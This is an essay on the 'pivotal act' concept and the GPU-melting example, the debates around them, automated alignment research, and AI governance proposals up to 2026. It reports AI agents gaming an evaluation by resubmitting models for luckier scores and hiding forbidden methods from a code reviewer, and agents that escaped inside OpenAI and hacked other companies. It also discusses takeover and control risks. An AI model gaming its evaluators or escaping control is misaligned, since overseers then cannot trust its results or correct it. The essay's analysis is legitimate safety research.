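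A critic of the term made a related complaint under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, arguing that it divides all possible actions into those that count and those that don't, with nothing in between, and encourages people to think up heroic deeds. The critic thought "Nanobots which will destroy GPUs" was attractive because it is a definite story, while the real problem is messy, and argued that people don't usually make complicated systems safe through heroism. A SWAT team that stormed the control room at Chernobyl could have prevented the disaster, but nuclear plants are safe mostly because many layers of protection keep one failure from leading to the next. The critic challenged readers to name one pivotal act from the past three billion years.

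A defender replied that this was too general. AGI is new, so a rule of thumb about past situations can't show whether it is an exception, even if complicated situations rarely depend on one event. A lack of heroes in history also doesn't make AGI less dangerous. The defender also thought the critic had the psychology backward. A pivotal act looks harder than a gradual process because somebody has spelled it out, and people who stay vague never have to face the difficulties.

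Raemon took a middle position. He thought that people who find the idea unhelpful should stop using the term but shouldn't weaken its meaning, because others can use it to ask how a plan would get humanity out of the period of acute risk. Humanity has to get out somehow, and many plans that sound helpful wouldn't achieve that, even combined.

Whether small contributions can add up to an exit from the period of danger depends partly on whether they keep cutting the yearly risk fast enough for the total to stay small. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe stays at 5 percent a year. The chance of surviving fifty years is then 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, and it keeps falling toward zero. Reducing the risk to 1 percent a year only slows the decline. But if steady improvements halve the yearly risk every five years, the chance of surviving forever is about 68 percent, even though no single year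 contains a pivotal act.

Christiano is right that ending the period of acute risk doesn't require one decisive event, and Raemon is right to ask for more than a list of helpful projects. Anyone who relies on many contributions has to explain why the risk would keep falling as AI gets more powerful and cheaper to build. The contributions must also not all fail together. Thirty independent measures that each remove 5 percent of the remaining risk would leave about 21 percent of the original risk. But if a careless company can ignore all thirty, the risk from that company doesn't change.

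People also argued about whether they should be able to discuss pivotal acts without embarrassment. The defender in the June discussion objected less to pivotal processes than to treating advocates of pivotal acts as villains. The defender argued that even someone who saw only a 10 percent chance that such an act would be necessary should want people to think it through beforehand, because the alternative is a rushed, last-minute plan. The critic of the term put the chance that a *planned* pivotal act would be the solution at 2 to 5 percent. The defender gave about the same chance that, if the future is saved, pivotal processes will be what saves it, and proposed that each side publicly describe the other's idea as worth considering.

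That seems sensible for discussion among researchers, and it doesn't really conflict with Critch's warning, which was about institutions that intend to carry out such an act. But it is hard to keep discussion separate from intent, because a rival laboratory that reads a careful public analysis of how to destroy its hardware may still feel threatened, even if the analysis was only scholarship.

### What AI alignment researchers could do by 2026

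Nobody could test the first of Christiano's three routes in 2022, because AI systems couldn't yet do much alignment research. Christiano expected them to become useful for it well before they became catastrophically dangerous, but Yudkowsky had told Ngo that such research would require more dangerous abilities than designing nanosystems would.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents in August 2026 on ten known alignment problems, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and giving in to tricks that get around safety rules. For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and used it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate evaluator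 scored the result. The agents could see each other's results but were not allowed to copy the behavior of a stronger model. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

On all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. Their best methods also mostly worked in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents surpassed the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of their lead is luck.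 But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

They also ran an early experiment closer to Christiano's picture, in which today's AI helps align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. This brought the unfinished version's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the model Anthropic released after full training. The audit covered only the same ten problems, and the unfinished version had already had some alignment training.

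This is evidence for Christiano's view. Opus 4.8 did useful alignment research at low cost, though it was nowhere near able to build nanosystems that could melt GPUs. That also counts to some extent against Yudkowsky's ranking of the dangers. He could answer that this isn't the kind of alignment research he meant. People had already built a test for each of the ten problems, and finding a training method that raises a known score is the part of the job that doesn't require trusting the researcher's judgment.

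AI did much worse at tasks that required judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better, and compared the answers with those of experienced researchers who had discussed the proposals and felt strongly about them. Over 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and Baig and colleagues estimated that another human researcher would agree 77 percent of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so almost all the models could have been guessing. The researchers might also be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

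The weakness extends beyond safety. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers people later published in four areas of AI. The agents were reasonably good at finding the directions a field was taking, but much worse at choosing the concrete approaches its researchers pursued.

Poor judgment would matter less if people could catch the mistakes it causes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that in alignment research they often can't, even when the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. The paper points out that developers can't safely release a powerful AI to find out whether it will do serious harm, so they have to infer this from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Training an AI to produce work that people approve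 of removes only the errors they notice.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how the pieces of evidence fit together, a difficulty for any plan built on many contributions. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly finding a system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If copies of the same AI wrote all ten and share one blind spot, that chance could be as high as 20 percent. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more correlated than human research for this reason, and there will be far more of it to sort through.

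Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the August experiment. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and a few agents tried to disguise a forbidden method from the program that reviewed their code. None of the cheats became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might do better. Chen and colleagues also expect alignment progress to slow relative to capabilities progress, because the harder failures may appear only during days of independent work, when each test takes much longer than 30 minutes.

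Better methods do nothing about a rival who won't use them, which was Yudkowsky's original reason for wanting a pivotal act. But Sonnet 5's best recipe needed only about 2,400 training examples, made from simple templates and public data, so a company in a hurry would save very little by leaving it out. That could reduce the risk from developers who neglect safety because it is slow and expensive. It wouldn't help with failures that appear only once a system is strong enough to deceive or kill the people testing it, which are the main subject of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*.

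## How the example was misread and what it did to reputations

According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, most people who talked about pivotal acts had picked up the term from context. Some of them also met the GPU example as a short phrase without the message around it. *Pivotal act*, an entry on a small reference wiki, lists Yudkowsky's sentence as its first example and quotes nothing else from the message. Some of the misreadings that followed are half right, which makes them harder to correct than the ones that are simply wrong.

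### That it was a plan

The sentence is phrased as a command ("Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them"), so it looks like an instruction when quoted alone. Yudkowsky rejects the idea in the next sentence of the log, but a reader who has only the quotation can't know that.

One commenter had always assumed that Yudkowsky mentioned nanotechnology as a stand-in for whatever an AGI might invent, and thought that was fair enough, but found it much less convincing as "a specific, practical plan for what to do with a narrow AI". Even people who understood that the example was hypothetical worried that others would not. In the exchange about Iceland, the skeptical commenter reminded readers that neither he nor Yudkowsky was proposing to melt anything, and added that he wouldn't support it "unless done legally".

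Yudkowsky did not plan to melt the world's GPUs, but a critic who says he did may still have a reasonable complaint about the equally drastic act he wanted.

### That it was the smallest act that would be enough

Yudkowsky said he used the example to talk about "the requisite power level", and that its level seemed about right to him. "About right" means approximate, not an exact minimum, and nine months later, in *AGI Ruin*, he called the example a mild overestimate. But the word "requisite" makes it natural to misread him as saying that an AI that can't melt all the GPUs is too weak to help.

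The mistake could affect how people judge safety work. The critic who compared AI safety to nuclear plants complained that Yudkowsky and those who think like him divide AIs into strong ones, which can perform a pivotal act, and weak ones, which can't, and then sort everything else to match. A tool for looking inside an AI, for example, "helps with weak systems" but not with strong ones. If melting the GPUs marks the boundary, the boundary is a little too high, and some useful work may be wrongly classed as helping only with weak systems.

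Other readers thought the act was too small, because they pictured a single melting after which people would build new GPUs. The skeptic in the Iceland exchange had read it that way, and said this was "not weird" given the phrasing. That defense is fair, because "melt" describes something that happens once, and Yudkowsky explained the permanent ban on new clusters only in the comments.

### That the argument depends on nanotechnology

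Many people who doubt that molecular machines are possible think their doubt defeats Yudkowsky's whole case. One commenter kept having to reply that a superintelligence wouldn't need machines that can melt GPUs to defeat humanity, because existing weapons and biotechnology would be enough.

That answers the objection as it applies to the danger, but the example is about the remedy, which depends more on nanotechnology than the danger does. Yudkowsky hoped for an AI that was brilliant at one kind of engineering and thought very little about people. This plan requires a technology that is powerful enough to stop every other AGI project and that an AI can design without understanding minds. Nanotechnology was his candidate. The commenter who objected to the "practical plan" thought the technologies a pivotal act needs might be impossible to design without thinking about minds, and asked why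 anyone should assume otherwise.

If nanotechnology turned out to be impossible, the danger would remain and one of the proposed ways out would be gone. Other ways might still exist, and one commenter suggested that an AGI could use propaganda instead of weapons, which might avoid angering governments. But that would require an AI that is very good at manipulating people, the kind Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

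### That a pivotal act is an attack on rivals

Arbital's definition requires a large, lasting good effect and doesn't mention rivals, so uploading fifty researchers counts although it attacks nobody. By April 2022, however, Critch was using the term in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* mostly for plans to "forcibly shut down all other A(G)I projects". He counted hacking, destroying hardware and making threats as force, and even mass media campaigns in which an AI turned the public against competitors so that they were legally forced to close.

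In June, Raemon complained about people who stretched the term in a different way, applying it to anything that would delay AGI "for a few years or decades". A commenter replied that a delay can qualify if somebody has a way to use the time. For example, six years is enough if a second plan is sure to work as long as humanity survives for six years after the first AGI. The commenter added that the acts Yudkowsky had suggested don't require a forecast of how much time is needed, because they let people delay for as long as they need. The answer was that the people Raemon had in mind had no second plan and had not known they needed one until someone told them in person.

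Arbital's effort to protect the definition put off at least one reader. The page calls stretching a guarded term "an unusually strong discourtesy", and this reader objected that a few people can't make something rude by declaring it so. The reader was also about 95 percent sure that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage the page describes were roughly half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. The reader gave up on the page and decided to keep using the term as other people did. Raemon thought this was an overreaction, since people used the term only because Yudkowsky had considered the idea important.

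Another commenter blamed the term "pivotal act" itself, saying that it sounds like something "a Literature professor or journalist might make up" and that a duller name, such as "gigayear benefit", might have kept its meaning better. Someone else thought any attempt to preserve a term's meaning would fail because jargon always changes, and advised people to use more words.

By November 2023, pivotal acts were so strongly associated with conquest that Johannes Mayer wrote *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are* to correct the impression. He was tired of hearing that letting a powerful AI loose on the world would be dangerous, as if doing so were the definition of a pivotal act. He wrote that a global institution would count if it regulated AI well enough to prevent a misaligned AGI, and so would eating ten bananas in sixty seconds if that somehow had the same effect.

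Mayer then conceded much of what he had set out to deny. He said that preventing every misaligned AGI requires a great deal of control over the world, so in that sense somebody has to take over the world "to a certain extent". He thought people who preferred regulation overlooked this, since successful regulation also needs a powerful enforcer. His correction removes the AI and the violence from the definition but leaves most of the power, which many people had objected to.

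Two commenters argued over the same point in another thread. One objected to describing pivotal acts as the work of a nearly all-powerful AI, since many people who take the idea seriously, including Yudkowsky, look for an act that a narrow AI could perform, such as an AI that only does nanoscale engineering. The other replied that this changed little, because melting GPUs was "only an example" and nobody could hope to carry out the real act with a narrow AI without an outline of it. The second commenter thought the deeper problem was political, because "pivotal act" was a nice name for a minority using overwhelming power to make the majority obey, and whatever the minority built for the purpose would be "undeniably a weapon". The first commenter broadly accepted this account of the politics but doubted that the idea would make the race worse. They also agreed that rules strict enough to stop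 people from training AI across many home computers would be rather authoritarian too.

*What are "pivotal acts"?*, a page of questions and answers about AI safety, now says that the term "typically" refers to unilateral action with powerful AI, such as destroying important computing hardware, but that Yudkowsky coined it for something more specific. That seems to describe accurately how people use the term. The broader usage becomes a misreading only when somebody attributes it to Yudkowsky or concludes that an international agreement could never be pivotal.

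### A title that its author took back

The 2024 LessWrong post "A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time" describes a limited AI that shuts down every competing project. The people in charge then have to choose the goal of a much more powerful successor. Although they are no longer racing other laboratories, pressures within their own group force them to choose before they have had time to think.

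A commenter objected that something that doesn't buy ample time "is not a pivotal act", and linked to Arbital. A second commenter checked the page and found that the objection was wrong, because uploading the fifty researchers counts as a pivotal act even though they might fail. The first commenter marked the correction "agreed", but readers still kept voting for the original objection until its agreement score reached plus seven.

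The author had meanwhile reread the 2022 discussion of Critch's post and found that nearly everybody on both sides seemed to use "pivotal act" to mean "shutting down all competing AI projects". Even Yudkowsky had apparently accepted that doing this would count as a pivotal act. The second commenter asked the author to keep the title, saying it was correct by both the definition and common usage.

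The author changed the title anyway, for a different reason. A pivotal act is good by definition, and the author hadn't meant to imply that launching this AI was good, since it might help somebody build a successor with a terrible goal. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* index lists the post under its new title, which attributes the lack of time after an AI has shut down its competitors to "Internal Time Pressure." The new title is clumsy, but it describes what the AI does without approving of it. The November 2021 revision, which was meant to make the term clearer, had made the old title ambiguous.

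People still apply the term to real companies. In late November, CA23 (2026) argued in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then "gamble on a pivotal act". CA23 is an outsider who inferred this from the company's behavior. In 2022, Critch had named Anthropic among the laboratories that did not seem to believe in pivotal acts.

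### That it is the same as the ban he called for in 2023

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for governments to stop large AI training runs everywhere and to enforce the ban. People might confuse this proposal with the GPU example because GPUs are central to both and both involve stopping people who don't want to stop, but clear cases of this confusion are hard to find.

The ban in the article differs greatly from the example, in which a small team acts without permission and needs an aligned AGI to do it. Governments would impose the ban openly, with powers they already have and without an AGI. The ban is also unlikely to be the unnamed act of 2021, because Yudkowsky preferred that act for being easier to *align*, and a ban doesn't require aligning anything.

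Confusing the example with the 2023 proposal can also make him look more moderate than he is. Because he said he didn't advocate melting the GPUs, some readers may remember him as someone who generally doesn't mean what he says, and wrongly assume he didn't mean the 2023 proposal either.

### Did the denial reassure anyone?

Yudkowsky expected outrage and wrote under the first log that if "any children get indignant" about doing something other than letting the world end, he could give them "child-reassuring reasons" why nobody would really melt the GPUs. He again cited the amount of alignment work involved. Neither that reason nor the comparison to a child would do much to reassure someone worried about other people's property.

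One reader quoted Yudkowsky's original message and asked, "Has this reassured a single concerned person, ever?" The reader thought Yudkowsky was telling people who objected to an act of war that he only wanted something similarly extreme, and was announcing in advance that this would also be unacceptable.

Somebody answered, "It reassures me". This person explained that people in policy debates pay close attention to what a statement implies in context, so a speaker who names a real option sounds as if he is campaigning for it. An example he openly disowns makes it clearer that the discussion is theoretical.

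The person who felt reassured had been worried that Yudkowsky was trying to get a particular act carried out, and the disclaimer does help with that. The person who asked the question was worried about what he would support instead, and the disclaimer makes that worry worse. One satisfied reader is enough to answer the question as literally asked, but is very little evidence of how most people reacted.

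### What it did to reputations

Critch gives the most direct evidence that people were saying such things in public. At events for effective altruists and rationalists, he repeatedly heard that some AI laboratory "should just melt all the chip fabs as soon as they get AGI". (Fabs are chip factories.) When he pressed people, some said that of course they didn't mean it, but at least a dozen others did mean it and told him that shutting down the other laboratories by force was "the only morally right thing for them to do".

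This is one man's recollection, and he was arguing against the people he described. He didn't say how many people he had talked to, so a dozen could be a large or tiny share of them. He also didn't mention Yudkowsky's sentence in his post. The log had been public for five months by then, and the jokes obviously resemble Yudkowsky's example, though they were about factories and his example was about GPUs. The people joking may have adapted his example or picked up older talk from the same circles.

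Critch reports that some people held the view and that others joked about it. He only predicted that the jokes could "really freak people out", and that he expected distrust and racing from laboratories that planned such an act was also a prediction. Christiano, too, was warning about how people would react, rather than reporting reactions, when he judged such plans toxic. A reader of Critch's post worried especially about people who urge such an act on laboratories they have no influence over. The reader called this "potentially the worst of both worlds", harmful to talk about and of little practical use.

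*AI Safety Endgame Stories*, a forum post, argues that people who look for a story in which they personally and clearly save the world will mostly come up with stories about gaining power. It calls the pivotal-act framing "particularly dangerous" for that reason. This is plausible, but it is again an argument about tendencies, and the post gives no count of people who changed their behavior.

The idea's reputation probably depended a good deal on the audience. The critic who compared AI safety to nuclear plants thought that on LessWrong pivotal acts were close to orthodoxy, and the stigma instead fell on gentler proposals, which people dismissed as too optimistic. People in the wider world didn't think in these terms, but the critic expected them to be suspicious of many such proposals if they ever paid attention.

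AI safety has since received a great deal of attention, but this example has received no noticeable share of it. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) listed the kinds of backlash the field had met. Critics had attacked it for wanting to keep AI models private and for depending on billionaires' money. Journalists had described it as a kind of conspiracy, AI ethics researchers had asked whose values the machines would follow, and a movement had formed to speed up open-source AI. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, attributed much of this to the field's habit of seeking power, and warned that people who feel responsible for "ensuring" a good outcome tend to start controlling others.

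The GPU example is not on his list, although Yudkowsky had written the original message to him. The list consists of broad categories, so the omission is only weak evidence that the example did no conspicuous damage. A later commenter doubted that more cooperative behavior would have prevented the backlash, arguing that almost any issue in American politics becomes polarized once enough people care about it. If that is right, it would be hard to isolate the effect of one sentence in a chat log.

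Press or academic criticism that cites the GPU example is hard to find, though some may well exist. Reactions to the 2023 article are much easier to trace. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a forum post about the article, reported with a clip that it came up at a White House press briefing. One commenter said the article first made him worry about Yudkowsky's judgment and public statements, because he found it overconfident and in places misleading. Yudkowsky's reputation therefore suffered with at least this one reader, but because of a proposal he meant seriously.

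Nobody seems to have measured the harm done by the GPU example, though it wouldn't be very difficult to try. A researcher could show the original message to some machine-learning engineers and government officials, show others a version without the GPU example, and ask both groups how willing they would be to work with whoever wrote it. Until then, the claim that the example damaged AI safety's reputation is a reasonable guess.

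A defender of pivotal acts thought people worried too much about damage to reputations. The defender argued that humanity is in danger partly because everybody adjusts what they say to sound acceptable, and that it would be better to blurt out one's real views and accept the consequences. That may be good advice, but it is an awkward defense of this example, because Yudkowsky kept the act he really had in mind to himself and wrote that he used the GPUs to "dodge around" the political problem.

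## 2023 to 2026: from one laboratory's act to a halt by governments

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky replied in *TIME* magazine that month that six months was far too short. More than sixty years had passed between the first idea of AI and the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.

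He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement started building a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

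The halt would do much of what the nanomachines were meant to do. It would shut down the big clusters, ban new ones, and tighten the limit as software improves. It wouldn't require an AGI, because governments already have spies, customs officers and air forces to enforce it.

### The threat of force

Yudkowsky wrote that governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a violation of the ban, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. He didn't propose using nuclear weapons, though some critics wrote as if he had. A defender argued that every law ultimately rests on force, and that governments would threaten to bomb a data center so that nobody builds it.

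One reader correctly objected that the threat also covered countries that had never signed anything, which goes beyond enforcing a treaty. Critch's network of EMP emitters had the same problem with countries that refused to join. Another reader pointed to two cases in which one country had bombed facilities in another without starting a war, but neither target belonged to a nuclear power, and bombing a data center in China or Russia would carry a greater risk of war.

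A critic who put the risk from AI below 20 percent called the plan "absolutely insane", while someone else thought even 10 to 20 percent would justify a response on roughly this scale. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear war would kill half of all people and a misaligned AGI would kill everyone. Counting only expected deaths, a ban that lowered the risk from AI by ten percentage points would justify adding up to twenty points to the risk of nuclear war. Counting future generations as well would favor the ban more. A fairly low estimate of the danger from AI therefore doesn't rule the plan out. A stronger objection is that bombing a nuclear power might raise the risk of nuclear war by far more than twenty points and might not stop the project. The plan looks reasonable only if the threat of bombing is so clear and believable that nobody has to carry it out.

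### Why MIRI stopped relying on the first AGI project

In a 2025 appeal to donors, MIRI wrote that until about 2022 it had focused mainly on technical research into how to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe, and that it had since turned to raising the alarm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI's governance team, dates the start of this change to mid-2023, a few months after the *TIME* article.

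Yudkowsky had given up hope earlier. In a post on April 1, 2022, ostensibly a joke, he announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy and wrote that humanity obviously "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), explains the reasoning in more detail. ASI means AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. After two decades of work on alignment, MIRI thought the field was nowhere near being able to give an ASI the right goals, and that getting there could take several generations of researchers. It did not think more money would help much in the short run. The leaders of a crash program would have to tell the few sound proposals from the lethal ones, possibly rejecting every proposal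 at first, and MIRI thought too few people could do that. It also considered it unsound to use unaligned AIs for the job.

A pivotal act of the kind Yudkowsky described in 2021 requires an AGI that does what its operators want. If nobody can build one in time, even a careful, well-intentioned project with a long lead can't carry out the act. In 2017, MIRI hoped for a project with trustworthy leaders and tight security. By 2025, it rejected the idea that the "right" people could solve the problem by building ASI before the "wrong" ones. MIRI wrote that whoever builds an ASI doesn't have it, because "the ASI has you". The act that Yudkowsky wouldn't name in 2021 presumably fails for the same reason, since he preferred it because aligning an AGI to perform it would be easier.

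MIRI still lacked confidence in governments. *The Problem* warns that clear evidence of danger may not produce the political will for a halt, and that stopping will get more expensive as the economy comes to depend on AI. But Yudkowsky had ranked politics as the easier problem as early as 2021, and by 2025 MIRI had mostly run out of alternatives.

### An off switch and a limit of eight chips

MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing ASI, but its first request is for an "off switch", a set of arrangements that would let governments stop advanced AI work if they chose to. Governments would identify everyone involved, track the hardware, and require that advanced work take place in a limited number of secure, monitored locations. They would also agree beforehand on who orders a shutdown and what happens next. MIRI hopes that people who don't expect extinction will support this too, because it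 would help in smaller emergencies, such as AIs getting stuck in loops with each other and slowing down the internet.

In a post subtitled *One Year Closer*, written for the first anniversary of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and the public learned in August that it was worse than the first announcements had implied. Before the disclosure, an off switch would have been of little use, because the officials in charge of it wouldn't have known there was anything to switch off. An off switch therefore needs a duty to report incidents as well as a list of chips.

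Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published in September 2025, proposes that nobody may own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs without international monitoring. *More Was Possible*, Collier's review of the book, criticizes this as unworkable. A standard AI server holds about eight GPUs, so a small company or university department with two servers would need inspectors, though it could keep the servers. The limit is close to those of one and then four GPUs that Yudkowsky had set for his nanomachines, but the book's proposal lets people have more chips if they allow monitoring of how the chips are used.

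A fixed limit of eight GPUs would not work for the decades that MIRI thinks alignment may take. If an AGI initially needed 100,000 GPUs, the made-up figure used earlier, better software would make eight enough after about 17 years. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit, as the *TIME* article proposed, or slow software progress. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to the review, the book proposes treaties, gathering computing hardware in monitored places, and also halting research that could lead to superintelligence. A ban on research is harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because inspectors can count chips but researchers can work on an idea with just a notebook.

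Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI turned the proposal into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would limit the size of training runs and track chips, but preserve access to safe AI applications already in use. They admit that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

The GPU example and the draft treaty both rely on controlling chips worldwide. MIRI thinks rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough, for the same reason that one careful laboratory was not enough in 2017. Under the treaty, governments would instead act openly and by agreement, with tools they already have. They could also correct mistakes, for example by reopening a hospital's computer room that an inspector had wrongly closed. A team that released a trillion flawed machines might have no way to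 call them back.

### When a state performs the act

Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three others. In their "Halt", the world builds the off switch and then stops frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that it can continue safely. In the "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to take control of AI development everywhere. "Light-Touch" is roughly the present situation, with private companies and few rules. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow each other down by threatening to wreck each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four kinds of risk:

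| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are the judgment of two people who favor the Halt, and the low risk of war seems optimistic compared with the *TIME* article. A low rating makes sense if the great powers have already agreed, but getting reluctant countries to join could be much more dangerous.

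The US National Project is the option in the table closest to the pivotal act of 2021. One actor builds advanced AI first, turns its lead into a decisive advantage, and then controls what everyone else may build. Commenters had objected that the team melting the GPUs could be arrested, a problem this option would avoid because a government is harder to stop that way than a laboratory. But MIRI's own researchers now rate it high on three of the four risks and recommend against it.

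"Bad lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for instance under a stable global dictatorship. This column is the most relevant to the GPU example, which assumes that somebody has already solved alignment. Solving alignment would remove most of the first risk, but it could make the risk of bad lock-in worse, because an AI that reliably obeys its operators will also obey operators who want to rule. Barnett and Scher list "authoritarian power grabs" among the ways a national project could fail. The minimality principle does not protect against this, because it limits what the AI thinks about, while the danger comes from what the operators ask for next.

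Barnett and Scher rate the Halt only "mid" for lock-in, presumably because any body that could stop AI research worldwide would also be powerful. They concede that the Halt is "not a complete strategy". Somebody would still have to decide when to resume research, a question Yudkowsky had also left open.

### If every state can wreck the others' projects

Threat of Sabotage resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state that fears a rival will gain a decisive military advantage from AI can interfere with the rival's project. If every state expects this, none gains much by racing, and the threat alone may be enough to deter them.

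Under this arrangement, several governments can disable advanced AI projects, and each uses that power on the others. This makes it harder for one operator to rule the world and requires neither an aligned AGI nor a treaty, but no one is in charge of keeping the peace. Barnett and Scher worry that the arrangement is stable only if states can see each other's projects clearly and can reliably damage them. Both conditions probably held in 2025, when training a frontier model took many thousands of advanced chips, but they might not continue to hold.

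The two conditions multiply. Suppose a state has a 90 percent chance of noticing a rival's project and an 80 percent chance of stopping a project it has noticed. The rival then fails 72 percent of the time. If winning is worth twice what the rival loses through sabotage, racing pays only when the chance of failure is below two-thirds, so the threat works. If the chance of being noticed drops to 60 percent, the rival fails only 48 percent of the time and will race. (All of these numbers are made up.)

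The value of winning matters even more. If winning is worth ten times the loss, sabotage has to succeed about 91 percent of the time to deter anyone, and leaders may well think a decisive advantage over every other country is worth more than that. Leaders who believe MIRI's account, in which the winner dies with everyone else, don't need to be deterred. The threat of sabotage is therefore weakest against the leaders who are most confident that they can control what they build.

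Sabotage also conflicts with computer security. Barnett and Scher note that security has to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the AI but weak enough for governments to get in. By late 2026, it seemed too weak to prevent such theft.

### How long a lead anyone has

In Yudkowsky's example, only a very few groups would have AGI for a period of three months to two years. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be close together. In early December, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model, but that he was still mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 because the new model had become less useful in many ways. This is one person's judgment, but it doesn't suggest that either company had a long lead.

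He also wrote as if the American companies' closed models had a large lead over everyone else's. These companies may therefore be well ahead as a group, even if none is far ahead of the others. A group lead is not enough for a pivotal act, which has to stop the other leading companies too.

If the leader is three months ahead, the bottom of Yudkowsky's range, it would have time for about one round of building and testing, based on the delivery times given by the engineer who wrote about pivotal acts in 2022.

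The comparison covers only released models, and the companies may have stronger ones. A short lead could also matter more if progress sped up. If AI made research ten times faster, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now, as in the hypothesis of fast local takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought there was a substantial chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research would exist in 2027. The close race of 2026 suggests that no developer has a long lead yet, but it doesn't rule out that one will get such a lead later.

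### Whether anyone will accept limits

In 2021 Yudkowsky expected so little from governments and companies that he treated the problem as a technical one. By late 2026 both were at least talking about limits. In September, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions.

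On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. In November, Trump and President Xi of China discussed AI.

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Mowshowitz also noted a second essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the need to "pace the frontier". In it, he outlined legislation in five parts and listed steps that Anthropic had taken on its own.

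This is much more than Yudkowsky expected, and respectable people can now propose a limit on AI. Even his own book has drawn praise from a strange mix of people. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien mention the actress Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. A congressman held the book up in the House in January 2026.

But none of these measures stops anyone from training a larger model. The Accord is voluntary, so it could still turn out like the unenforced statement of principles that Shulman predicted in 2022.

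### Christiano's forecast

Christiano, who in 2022 had objected to pivotal acts as a needless bid for power, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee. Speaking as a private citizen on November 16, 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" of an AI takeover within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and said the risk of takeover would be significantly higher than 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed.

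If a takeover requires superintelligence, the risk of one within the year is at most one in three, even if developers go at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, sums up the message as a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. That figure must cover more than one year or include disasters other than a takeover.

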